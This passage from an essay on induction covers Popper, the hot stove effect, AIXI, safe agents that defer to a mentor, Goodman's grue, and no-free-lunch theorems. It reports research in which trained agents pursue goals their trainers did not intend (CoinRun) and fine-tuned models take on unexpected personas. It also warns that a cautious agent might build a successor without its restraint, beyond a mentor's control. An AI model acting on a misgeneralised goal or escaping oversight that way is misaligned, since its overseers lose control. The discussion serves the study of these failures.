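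Now suppose that one creature in 1,000 started out with the rule "repeat the input", and the rest were spread evenly as before. Only one in 6,859 (19³) of the others survives the first three days, so the rule-followers then make up about 87 per cent of the population, and about 88 per cent of all survivors pass the fourth test. The population learned even though no individual creature did, and it could do so only because it started with a bias towards a rule that happened to be right. Ebtekar and his co-authors point out that selection here works exactly like Bayesian updating, with the initial population as the prior. A reflex is therefore the product of an earlier induction, and it fails when the environment stops resembling the one that shaped it.

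### Popper's agent

Popper's agent is a more serious candidate, because it thinks about what to do and, Popper claimed, does so without induction. He held that observations never make a theory probable. On his account, scientists propose theories, deduce predictions from them and try to refute the theories by testing those predictions. He called a theory that has survived severe tests corroborated, but insisted that its degree of corroboration describes only its past performance and implies nothing about its future performance. He thought people should not *rely* on any theory when they act, since nobody can show that any theory is true, but that they should *prefer* the best-tested one because they have to choose.

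The chapter *Induction*, a defence of Popper's view, holds that the practical problem is easily solved if the agent may accept some universal generalisations as true. An agent that accepts "all bread nourishes" and sees a loaf can conclude by deduction alone that the loaf will nourish. The difficulty is in how the agent chose that generalisation.

Salmon argued against Popper for years that if corroboration implies nothing about the future, it is hard to see why an agent that wants to know about the future should choose by it. Infinitely many generalisations are consistent with everything anyone has observed, and they disagree about what comes next. John Watkins, defending Popper, answered that an agent forced to choose has nothing else to go on. Salmon replied that it could toss a coin, or choose the theory whose statement has the fewest letters. Watkins must have meant that there is no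 other *rational* basis, but showing that the alternatives are irrational would not make corroboration rational. Salmon said the same reasoning could be used to defend fortune cookies, because if the Humean sceptic is right, no method of prediction is more rational than they are.

Popper's fuller reply was about proposals for action, not theories. He argued that a rational agent wants its plans to survive criticism, and that critics will use the best-tested theories available, so a plan that ignores those theories will not survive. He anticipated the question of why critics should use modern medicine and not phrenology, and answered that people should adopt critical methods that have themselves withstood severe criticism. Salmon objected that Popper could not cite his method's survival when that method was what was being criticized. He compared Popper's advice to a "No smoking" sign, which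 predicts nothing but still affects what happens in the room. Similarly, a report on a theory's past tests makes no claim about the future, but the instruction to act on the best-tested theory has large consequences for the future, and Popper had given no argument for that instruction. Reichenbach had at least tried to give an argument for his own rule.

Some of Popper's followers reply that no such argument is needed. Miller (2007), in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*, calls it a mistake to think that justification matters to rationality. He would replace the insoluble problem of what theories are based on with the soluble one of how to expose their faults. According to a letter in The New York Review of Books, good reasons would be useless even if people could get them. Salmon also suspected that Popper's belief in a real, orderly world reintroduced the assumption that nature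 is uniform. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010) answers that this belief is another conjecture, which people should keep as long as it withstands criticism.

This position is consistent, but it gives up a lot. A Popperian can say that the theory "people who step out of fourth-floor windows float" has failed its tests, but not that the next person to step out will probably fall. Popperians still take the stairs, however, and an agent that picks a theory by its past tests and then relies on that theory to stay safe in the next case is using induction, whether or not it calls the result probable. It can therefore make the same errors as any other inductive learner. Russell's chicken had tested "the man brings food every morning" a hundred times without refuting it before the man wrung its neck.

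Popper's account also describes science poorly. Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, credits him with taking Hume's argument more seriously than Russell or Reichenbach did. But when sceptics attacked evolutionary theory and climate science, the US National Academy of Sciences and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defended them with sustained inductive arguments.

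### The hot stove effect

Agents therefore face all the errors that forecasters face, plus others that arise because an agent's choices determine what evidence it gets. The weighted-average forecaster received the outcome of every round, so it could score every method, including those it gave almost no weight. An agent that takes one action usually doesn't find out what the other actions would have led to.

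Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named one result of this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose option A always pays 1, and option B pays 3 or 0 with equal chance, so B pays 1.5 on average. An agent tries each once, then always takes the one with the higher average so far, staying with B if they are equal. Half the time, B's first payment is 0. The agent then never tries B again, so B's average stays at 0.

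An agent whose first payment from B is 3 can still be unlucky later. To find how often this happens, keep a score that goes up by 2 whenever B pays 3 and down by 1 whenever it pays 0. It shows how far B is ahead of A, and the agent drops B when the score first falls below zero. Let q be the probability that the score ever falls one point below its present level. The next payment either brings this about at once or raises the score by 2, and then the score must fall by three points, one at a time. So

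q = 1/2 + q³/2, which gives q = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62.

(q = 1 also solves the equation, but it can't be the answer here because the score rises by half a point per trial on average.) Out of 1,000 such agents, about 618 will end up choosing A for good and earn a third less than they could. These agents will all think that B pays less than 1 on average, even though they recorded their payments correctly.

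The error doesn't average out because the agent tends to correct only its overestimates. An agent that overrates B keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, while one that underrates B stops choosing it and doesn't. Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that merely choosing B less often is enough to bias beliefs against it. Denrell and March used the effect to offer another explanation of why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. They may have no such dislike and may simply have learned from experience, which makes variable options look worse than they are. Denrell has since applied the idea to discrimination. Someone who has a bad first meeting with a member of an unfamiliar group, and then avoids the group, misses the later meetings that would have changed her mind.

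When mistakes do little harm, the remedy is to keep trying the option that looks worse. If the agent chooses at random in one round out of every hundred, then over 10,000 rounds it will try B at least about 50 times, enough to estimate its value to within about 0.2. Once it has settled on B, it will return to A at random in one round out of 200 and lose half a unit each time. This loss averages 0.0025 per round, compared with 0.5 per round if it had stayed with A.

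### Traps

The agent loses little by exploring here because it can always go back to A. Suppose instead that a robot faces two levers. One gives a unit of reward in every later round, the other destroys the robot, and nothing in the levers' appearance or the robot's past distinguishes them. The left lever is deadly in one possible world, and the right lever is deadly in the other. Since the robot has the same information in both worlds, it must behave the same way in both until it pulls a lever.

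Let p be the probability that the robot pulls the left lever first, and r the probability that it never pulls either, which also counts as failure because it then earns nothing. If the left lever is deadly, the robot fails with probability p + r. If the right one is, it fails with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 + r, so at least one is one half or more. Every policy therefore fails at least half the time in one of the two worlds. Collecting more data does not help, because the robot can learn which lever is deadly only by pulling one, and it may not survive to use what it learns.

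The regret guarantees for forecasters avoided this problem because a forecaster could lose at most one unit in any round. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, note that traps make regret bounds impossible for agents in general environments. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite an earlier proof that any agent guaranteed to learn the best policy in the long run must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that would destroy it. Any sequence it left out might have led to the highest rewards.

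### An ideal agent that never explores

Perhaps an agent should explore only when its own beliefs make the risk worthwhile. AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, does this. It has unlimited computing power and starts with a prior, of a kind devised by Ray Solomonoff, that gives some weight to every computable environment. It updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected reward, discounting later rewards.

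In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that such an agent can get stuck in almost any behaviour. For any policy a computer could follow, such as "always choose A", there is an environment that behaves just like the agent's ordinary mixture of environments until the agent first departs from the policy, and then gives zero reward forever. They called this outcome hell, and they called a prior dogmatic if it gives such an environment a large weight.

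Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the prior gives this environment ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture. The two make identical predictions as long as the agent follows the policy, so no evidence it gathers while doing so can change the ratio of their weights. If the agent considers leaving the policy, it assigns a 10/11 probability to getting nothing and a 1/11 probability to getting at most 1, so it expects at most about 0.09. If it expects more than 0.1 from staying, it will stay, even if leaving would bring a reward of 1 at every step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself, by giving each environment a twin that punishes any departure from the policy.

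A bad prior does far less damage to a learner that only predicts than to one that also acts. Leike and Hutter recall that when a learner predicts a computable sequence without acting, changing the programming language that defines the prior changes the number of errors by at most a constant, because each outcome corrects the learner. An agent learns the value of the actions it takes but may not learn the value of the others. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can become very good at predicting what happens to it and still be completely wrong about everything it has never tried, so checking its predictions against events would not reveal the problem.

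Dogmatic priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter present them as unlucky or adversarial choices. The theorem shows that an agent can be perfectly Bayesian, with a prior that rules out no computable environment, and still do about as badly as any given computable policy. It doesn't show that a sensibly chosen prior would cause this behaviour. Leike and Hutter suggest adding a separate motive to explore, or optimism about the unknown. Either can get an agent to try actions that its prior wrongly treats as disastrous, but could also lead it to try actions that really are disastrous.

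### Deferring to a mentor

Another option is to let someone who already knows the environment do the exploring. In Cohen and Hutter's design the agent has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe, and who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step the agent:

1. ranks its models of the world by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a fixed share β of its belief, for example 95 per cent;
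2. finds the policy whose value is highest in the worst of these models;
3. draws at random, according to its beliefs, one model of the world and one of the mentor, and works out what following that mentor would be worth in that world;
4. defers to the mentor if this beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, the agent learns to favour the first.

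The safety guarantee is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody told it the event was bad. The proof uses the same kind of construction as the dogmatic prior. For any event E that is not too hard to compute, the agent's models include a copy of the true world in which rewards drop to zero forever once E happens. Before E happens, no evidence can count against this copy. If β is high enough, the copy always stays among the models the agent considers, so an agent that judges by the worst case won't cause E.

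The chance that this fails is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the true world's initial weight and c is the twin's weight as a fraction of w. If w is 1/100 and c is 1/1,000, β must be 99.99999 per cent to keep the chance of failure below 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true world has gained weight by the time the agent takes over.

Ebtekar and Cohen's simpler agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a terrible reward of −L that never actually occurs. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. A mentor takes over if the value the agent expects drops to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn what they know. Its policy is then at least about as good as the best mentor's on all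 but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. Ignoring constants, there are 100 exceptions in the first 1,000 steps and 10,000 in the first million.

The safety result is no longer probabilistic. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event and C is a constant, the agent never causes the event before a mentor has. But each extra bit of K doubles the L required, and the limit on how often the agent must hand over for safety grows in proportion to L. This limit doesn't grow with the agent's lifetime, but it can be large. It is about 1.4 million steps if L is 1,000, each step's reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, and the true world starts with a millionth of the weight.

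Both designs assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers. Neither is practical, since Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is not computable and Cohen and Hutter's is tractable only for very simple sets of models. The pessimism prevents good surprises as well as bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen admit that their agent may never achieve things that require abilities its mentors lack. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

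The most important assumption is that the mentor is safe, including in situations created by the agent's own earlier actions. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tested a fallback policy that takes over after a simulated robot gets into trouble. The policy succeeded 97 to 100 per cent of the time on two robots but only 70 to 91 per cent on a third, called Ant. Two earlier methods that use such a fallback failed on Ant in all ten runs, with tens of thousands of falls. The paper's explanation is that the robot kept returning to dangerous positions because it never learned to avoid them by itself. A fallback controller is not quite a mentor, and simulated falls do no damage, but these results show that a controller relied on for safety can be unreliable.

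With the two levers, a mentor helps only if it knows which one is deadly. It may have seen someone pull a similar lever, or it may know how the levers were built. Either way, it infers from past cases to this one. Whoever appointed the mentor also inferred from its past conduct that it would choose well again.

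## Why can the same data support opposite predictions?

A learner that expects the next case to resemble past ones must also decide in what respect it will resemble them. The bakery's six loaves fitted both a simple cut-off rule and a rule under which mouldy loaves become good again from day 9. Most people would call the second rule silly. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that it is hard to explain what is wrong with such rules. He called this difficulty the new riddle of induction.

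### Green and grue

Goodman invented a colour word, "grue". Choose a future time t, such as the start of 2050. A thing is grue if it is green and first observed before t, or blue and not observed before t. Things don't have to change colour at t to stay grue. A green emerald first observed last year is grue, and in 2060 it will still be both green and grue.

Every emerald examined so far has been green. All those examinations took place before 2050, so the emeralds have also all been grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally well. But if a miner digs up a new emerald in 2051, the first generalisation predicts that it will be blue and the second that it will be green.

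Observing more emeralds does not help decide between the two hypotheses, because both gave probability 1 to each emerald's looking green. Updating by Bayes' rule therefore leaves their odds unchanged. Someone who starts out thinking "all green" is a thousand times as probable as "all grue" will still think so after seeing a million emeralds, and someone who starts with the opposite odds will keep those.

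Laplace's rule of succession leads to a contradiction. After 100 green emeralds, it gives a probability of 101/102 that the next one will be green. But those emeralds were also grue, so it gives the same probability that the next one will be grue. If the next one is first observed after time t, it is 99 per cent likely to be green and 99 per cent likely to be blue by the same rule. The rule works only once someone has decided which property to count. Goodman aimed his riddle at Carnap and Carl Hempel, who hoped to find rules of induction in the logical form of statements. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same form.

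### The reply that grue mentions a time

Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on the words one starts from. Goodman used this to answer the objection that "grue", unlike "green", has a date in its definition, and that a proper generalisation shouldn't mention particular dates. He added a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if first observed before t and green otherwise. A child who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as her basic colour words would need "green" defined as "grue if first observed before t, and otherwise bleen", so for her "green" would be the word with a date in its definition.

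People can see whether a thing is green without consulting a calendar, but they can't do this for grue. That may well explain why they speak of green rather than grue, but it is a fact about human eyes and gives no evidence about the emeralds of 2051. An engineer could connect a camera to a clock so that it output "grue" and "bleen" directly, and a program that got all its data from that camera would have no record of green.

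The philosopher Frank Jackson made a better objection in 1975. A diner who has seen only red lobsters shouldn't expect lobsters in the sea to be red if she knows that the ones she saw were red because someone had cooked them. Similarly, the emeralds in museums are grue only because people found them before t. If nobody had, they would still have been green, and so not grue. Jackson's objection also gives anyone gathering data a good reason to check whether their way of collecting cases produced the pattern in them. That check would have revealed the problem with drawing only from the upper layer of the urn. But the objection relies on knowing that an emerald's colour doesn't depend on when people find it, and someone who expects all emeralds to be grue would deny that.

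### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution was based on how people have used the words "green" and "grue". People have often *projected* "green", meaning that they have observed green things and predicted that others would be green too, but hardly anyone has projected "grue". Goodman called a predicate with a long record of projection *entrenched*. When two hypotheses fit all the evidence but disagree about future cases, his rule is to reject the one whose predicates are much less entrenched. New scientific terms can still be projected, because they can inherit entrenchment from related older terms.

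Entrenchment plausibly describes how people choose, but it is a weak reason to expect the choice to be right. It is a fact about the history of language, and the colour of an undiscovered emerald does not depend on that history. A community that had always projected "grue" could follow Goodman's rule exactly and expect blue emeralds in 2051. Goodman did not claim otherwise. He thought that people justify rules of induction by bringing them into agreement with the particular inferences they accept, and that no further guarantee was possible.

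"Grue" would have survived every test that "green" has, because before 2050 nobody can observe a thing that is green and not grue. Past tests therefore don't justify preferring "green" as the more entrenched predicate. Natural selection can't separate the two either, because all human ancestors lived before 2050. Creatures that expected grue leaves would have behaved like creatures that expected green ones and left just as many descendants.

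### The agent that ignored the coin

Grue is artificial, but training data often fit several ordinary patterns, and the learner's inductive bias then determines which one it learns. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives what has become the standard example. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that bring it reward, to train a system to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward in the game.

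In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few of them. For the test, the experimenters put the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

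"Get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned identical rewards throughout training, so nothing in the agent's experience was evidence against the second. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its trainers didn't intend. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They think goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

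The agents mostly ignored the coins, but not completely. An agent that can't see coins will still bump into some of them on its way to the right, so the experimenters calculated how often such an agent would miss. The real agents missed somewhat less often than that, even when every coin in training had been at the end. Several descriptions of the learned goal were also possible, such as "go to the tall wall", but further experiments favoured "go to the right".

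In another of their tests, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then placed it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Calling this a mistake assumes that shape mattered and colour didn't, which the training never specified.

In these experiments the outcome was the same for different random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers that set the details of a training run, but the seed can sometimes change what a model learns. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) compares copies of the language model BERT trained on the same data, for tasks such as judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. The copies differed only in the seed, which fixed the order of the examples and the starting values of the last layer. Such copies often score about equally on test questions like those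 in training. On harder questions designed to expose superficial rules of thumb, some did well and others did badly. Training the same program on the same data can therefore produce different generalisations, and an ordinary test won't show which one a given copy has learned.

### Bird names and the nineteenth century

Large language models can generalise much further from their training data than the CoinRun agent did. In December 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported what they called weird generalization. They took a trained language model and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. These examples contained outdated names for birds. Afterwards the model answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the nineteenth century.

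The examples of old bird names fit both a narrow pattern, "use old names for birds", and a broad one, "answer as someone in the nineteenth century would". Both patterns lead to the same answers about birds but different answers about nearly everything else. A person who had read only the bird names might not have thought of the broad pattern, even though it fits them well.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that such effects are common. They assembled 6,575 small training datasets, each of which made a model more likely to behave in one of eight ways that the examples did not obviously suggest. One of the eight was answering as if in the nineteenth century. They did not repeat the bird experiment, but 85 per cent of their datasets for the nineteenth-century behaviour also produced it in all five other models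 they tried. The effects were often modest, however, and some did not recur when the researchers trained on the same dataset again, an instability that Betley's group had also seen.

People are poor at predicting these effects. Ye and colleagues showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them which of the eight behaviours each would produce. In 63 per cent of trials, the researchers picked a behaviour that the dataset did produce. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because many datasets produced several behaviours. A leading language model scored 86 per cent. When only the behaviour that the dataset was meant to produce counted as correct, the model scored 57 per cent and the researchers 21 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for guessing.

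Researchers don't agree on an explanation. One proposal is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, and fine-tuning selects one of these personas. Other proposals appeal to ordinary learning from the data or to the geometry of the model's internal representations. Ye and colleagues point out that each theory implies a way to predict which datasets have side effects, but that until recently there were too few examples to test any of the theories.

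Two papers have found regularities in how far a persona spreads. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared how often models showed a new persona on the subject of their fine-tuning with how often they showed it on other subjects. They converted each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 16 per cent becomes −1. When they compared the converted rates, the results lay close to a single straight line for models of different sizes and families. If, for example, the converted rate were always one lower on other subjects, a model that showed the persona 84 per cent of the time on its training subject would show it 50 per cent of the time on others, and a model at 50 per cent would fall to 16 per cent.

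Training for a shorter time reduced generalisation mostly because the model learned less. For unsafe behaviour, training only the later layers of the network still produced strong learning on the subject, but the model generalised less beyond it for a given amount of learning. The choice of which parts of a network to train therefore helps determine whether the model learns a narrow pattern or a broad one.

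A model's earlier training also affects what it learns from the same data. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports experiments that fine-tuned models under a particular opening text, or prefix. The new behaviour spread more widely beyond that prefix if earlier training had already altered the model's default persona. The examples in the second round could be the same in both cases, so the difference came from the earlier training.

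*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) works this out for networks simple enough to analyse exactly. To illustrate, suppose a program predicts a loaf's mould score by multiplying its warmth by one number and its dampness by another, then adding the results. Its only data come from a loaf with warmth 2, dampness 1 and a mould score of 2. The multipliers 1 and 0 fit this loaf exactly, and so do 0.8 and 0.4. For a loaf with warmth 0 and dampness 5, the first pair gives a mould score of 0 and the second gives 2.

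Among the solutions that fit the data, these networks find the one whose multipliers have the smallest sum of absolute values (here 1 and 0) in the "rich" training regime, and the one whose multipliers have the smallest sum of squares (here 0.8 and 0.4) in the "lazy" regime. The weights from pretraining, especially their relative scale, help determine which regime fine-tuning falls into, and therefore which solution the network learns.

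### A measured preference for simple functions

Earlier training can't be the whole explanation, because networks that start from random weights also generalise. They often have far more adjustable weights than training examples, so they could fit the examples in an enormous number of ways, most of which would predict new cases no better than chance. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) set out to measure which ways an untrained network favours.

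The experimenters chose a problem small enough that they could identify each function exactly. The input is seven yes-or-no values, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, and the output is yes or no. Each function from inputs to outputs can be written as a string of 128 bits, one for each input, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions. The experimenters gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They also estimated each function's complexity, K, by how well its string compresses. K is low for a string that repeats a short pattern and high for one with no pattern.

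Individual simple functions came up vastly more often than individual complex ones, with the probability of a function of complexity K falling roughly as 2^(−K). The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two trends cancel, and the network was about equally likely to compute a function of any given level of complexity. A somewhat slower fall in probability would upset this balance. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), functions with K = 100 would have a total weight of 2²⁰, ignoring constants, and functions with K = 20 a total of 2⁴. The network would then be about 65,000 times as likely to compute a function with K = 100 as one with K = 20.

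Earlier work had found similar preferences, but researchers could not vary them much, so they could not show that these preferences made networks generalise. Mingard and colleagues found a way to vary them, because in networks of a certain type, a wider spread of the random starting weights weakens the preference for simplicity. They trained networks with a narrow spread and a wide spread on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. When the correct function was fairly simple, the network with the weaker preference did much worse. It still favoured the simplest functions over the average one by a factor of about 10²⁵, but this did not outweigh the number of complex functions. A learner with no preference, which picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fitted the training data, did no better than chance.

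The calculation used for the emeralds also applies here. Each function that fits the training data gave those data probability 1, and every other function gave them probability 0, so any differences in probability among the functions that fit come from the network's starting preferences. Mingard and colleagues used this to predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks would learn, and the predictions matched the main trends. They could not do the full calculation for networks they trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs, but weakening the preference for simplicity again led to more errors.

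This is good evidence that small networks have the preference and that it matters, but weaker evidence about the largest models. Mingard and colleagues themselves think much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that training introduces. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that keeping a network's weights small already amounts to a very strong preference for simple functions. Ebtekar and colleagues reply, in effect, that it isn't yet clear whether practical training methods find the smallest weights. They also leave open whether networks favour everything a short program could compute.

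### Where simplicity misleads

A bias toward simple functions helps only if the correct function is simple. When Mingard and colleagues made the correct function very complex, the networks did badly whether their bias was strong or weak. The researchers also mislabelled a quarter or a half of the training digits, which made the pattern the networks had to learn more complex, and the advantage of the networks with a strong bias shrank.

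A more common problem is that the simplest pattern in the data is a shortcut. In CoinRun, "go to the right" was easier to learn than "find the coin", and Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn such substitutes whenever they are simpler than the intended goal or bring reward more often. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a problem that engineers have failed to solve for decades is suspect, because it probably relies on superficial features of the training set. A held-out test drawn from the same source will share those features. The paper proposes training a small network first. If it can solve a supposedly hard problem, the data probably contain a shortcut.

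The usual advice to prefer simple explanations conflicts with this only if one treats that advice as a universal law. A designer who knows that a task is hard has evidence about how complex the right answer is, and should use it. But that evidence has to come from outside the training set.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) observes that identifying a network's bias towards simple models does not explain why that bias is good for generalisation. Measurement can't settle that question. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of neural networks must reflect something deep about the structure of nature. They may be right, but their conclusion is itself an induction from past successes.

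Grue adds the difficulty that simplicity depends on vocabulary. The child who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" can describe grue emeralds more simply than green ones, but the opposite holds for someone who thinks in terms of green. A network's architecture determines its equivalent of a vocabulary, so one can at least measure what is simple for that network. But the training data for the bakery's program and the CoinRun agent could not show whether the world is simple in the same vocabulary.

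### What varied data can and cannot exclude

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, their agents became far better at going to the coin. An agent that always ran to the right would have lost at most 0.2 points per level on average (2 per cent of the coin's 10 points), but that loss was enough to distinguish the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level. These agents could find coins anywhere in a level, including places where no coin had appeared during training.

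In *Words as Difference Makers*, the philosopher Pietsch (2026) holds that large language models learn mainly through variation of this kind. He compares this to an experimenter changing one circumstance at a time to see whether the result changes. A model trained on a word in many contexts can learn which of the surrounding words make a difference to what comes next. Pietsch adds that the choice of architecture involves assumptions about the process of inference but none about language itself. That seems too strong given Mingard's results, in which changing only the starting weights altered which functions a network learned from the same examples.

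The training data also has to vary in the right way. The CoinRun levels varied a great deal in layout, but the agents still ran past the coin because its position never varied. In another maze game, the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner, and Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area in which it could appear. The agents improved, but they kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

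A trainer can separate two patterns only if she thinks of both. Once someone noticed that the coin was always on the right, the problem was easy to fix. Someone who foresaw the effect of the bird names could likewise add present-day answers on other subjects. But researchers who tried to predict effects of this sort did little better than guessing.

An agent might instead look for the ambiguity once it reaches a new setting. *CoinRun* (2023) reports on an agent that trained with coins at the right-hand end and then continued learning, without reward, in levels where the coin was elsewhere. It went for the coin, while a standard agent that had trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps did not reliably do so. The result comes from one game, and the paper was testing its own method. Because the new levels gave no reward, the agent could learn from them that the coin was no longer always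 at the right-hand end, but not which of the two the trainers cared about, so the method must have supplied that preference.

All the data in any training set, however carefully assembled, come from before the system is used, from places where someone could collect them, and from a world in which the finished system was not yet acting. A pattern that holds under those conditions but fails outside them will fit every example. Green emeralds found in 2050 would refute the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue if the cutoff date were the start of that year, but the same hypothesis with a 2051 cutoff would still fit every observation.

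## Must every learner fail in some possible worlds?

Goodman's riddle compares two patterns that fit the same data. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer calculated how well a learner does on average across every pattern that fits. Many people conclude from their results, known as the no-free-lunch theorems, that no learning method is better than any other, but this requires an assumption that nobody has justified. A weaker conclusion follows without it.

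### Three days of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* starts with an example in which someone gets a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings. Before eating each bowl, she predicts whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A prediction rule needs an answer for seven situations: before the first bowl, after one bowl (T or N), and after two (TT, TN, NT or NN). So there are 2⁷ = 128 possible rules.

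Whatever the rule predicts on a given morning, it will be right if the bowl turns out one way and wrong if it turns out the other. Each history therefore gives the rule a different pattern of right and wrong predictions, and the eight histories between them give all eight patterns. One pattern has no errors, three have one error, three have two, and one has three. The average share of wrong predictions is

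(0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1)/8 = 1/2.

This holds for all 128 rules. Someone who expects the first bowl to be tasty and each later bowl to be like the one before it is always right in TTT and always wrong in NTN. Someone who also expects a tasty first bowl, but expects each later bowl to be the opposite of the one before it, is always right in TNT and always wrong in NNN. Both are wrong half the time on average.

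The same counting argument applies to classification. Suppose a bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, and that these three features determine whether it is tasty. There are eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them tasty or not. Once a learner has tasted six kinds, four of the 256 labellings fit her observations, one for each way of labelling the other two. Whatever she predicts about those two, she is right about both in one labelling, about only one of them in two labellings, and about neither in the fourth.

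Ebtekar and colleagues give the count for a problem of any size. If there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen the correct outputs for m of the inputs, then k^(n−m) functions fit what it has seen. For any input it hasn't seen, each possible output is correct under k^(n−m−1) of those functions, or 1/k of them.

Wolpert and Schaffer proved a more general theorem, which also covers cases where the features don't fully determine the label. If all possible worlds count equally, every learner has an average error of 1/2 on yes-or-no questions outside its training set. The theorem is limited to new cases because a learner can often get old ones right by repeating the answers it saw. The result also depends on how errors are scored. If the loss is the square of the difference between forecast and outcome, then even with all worlds counted equally, a forecast of 1/2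 loses only 1/4 on average, while a flat yes or no loses 1/2.

### A world where nothing can be learned

The claim that all learners are equal on average depends on giving every world the same weight. In the oatmeal example, each history then has a probability of 1/8. TTT and TTN are equally probable, so after two tasty bowls the chance of a third is still one half. It would still be one half after a thousand tasty bowls, because under equal weights each new case is like a toss of a fair coin. If Russell's chicken had given equal probability to every sequence of fed and unfed mornings, it would have learned nothing about the next morning from a hundred feedings.

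Giving every world equal weight therefore amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. R. Bharat Rao and colleagues made this criticism in 1995. It makes the theorem much less surprising, since no learner does better than another where there is nothing to learn.

Other weights give other results. Laplace treated every value of the unknown chance θ as equally likely, which gives TTT and NNN a probability of 1/4 each and each of the other six histories 1/12. Under those weights, the person who expects each bowl to be like the last is wrong 39 per cent of the time on average, and the person who expects the opposite is wrong 61 per cent.

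Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that he ever recommended giving all possible worlds equal weight, and says he uses equal weights as a tool for comparing learners. A learner's expected error is the sum of its errors in all possible worlds, each weighted by that world's probability, so its performance depends on how well its assumptions match those probabilities. Wolpert points out that showing the probabilities to be unequal doesn't show which learner they favour. He also proves that if one learner does better than another under some sets of weights, it must do correspondingly worse under the rest.

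Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only repeats the problem at a higher level, because Wolpert now has to count all *sets of weights* equally. They also question what the probability of a world could mean. If it is someone's degree of belief, nobody is obliged to spread belief evenly, and philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the idea that ignorance requires it. If it is a physical chance, as Wolpert seems to have had in mind, he would need to explain what process picks worlds at random. In the 1990s he argued that people who use a learning method have to show that the true weights favour it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is his, because he claims that all methods are equal.

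They seem right about equality. But even without it, Wolpert's argument is a problem for someone who wants a proof that her method will work, because she can't rule out the worlds in which it fails.

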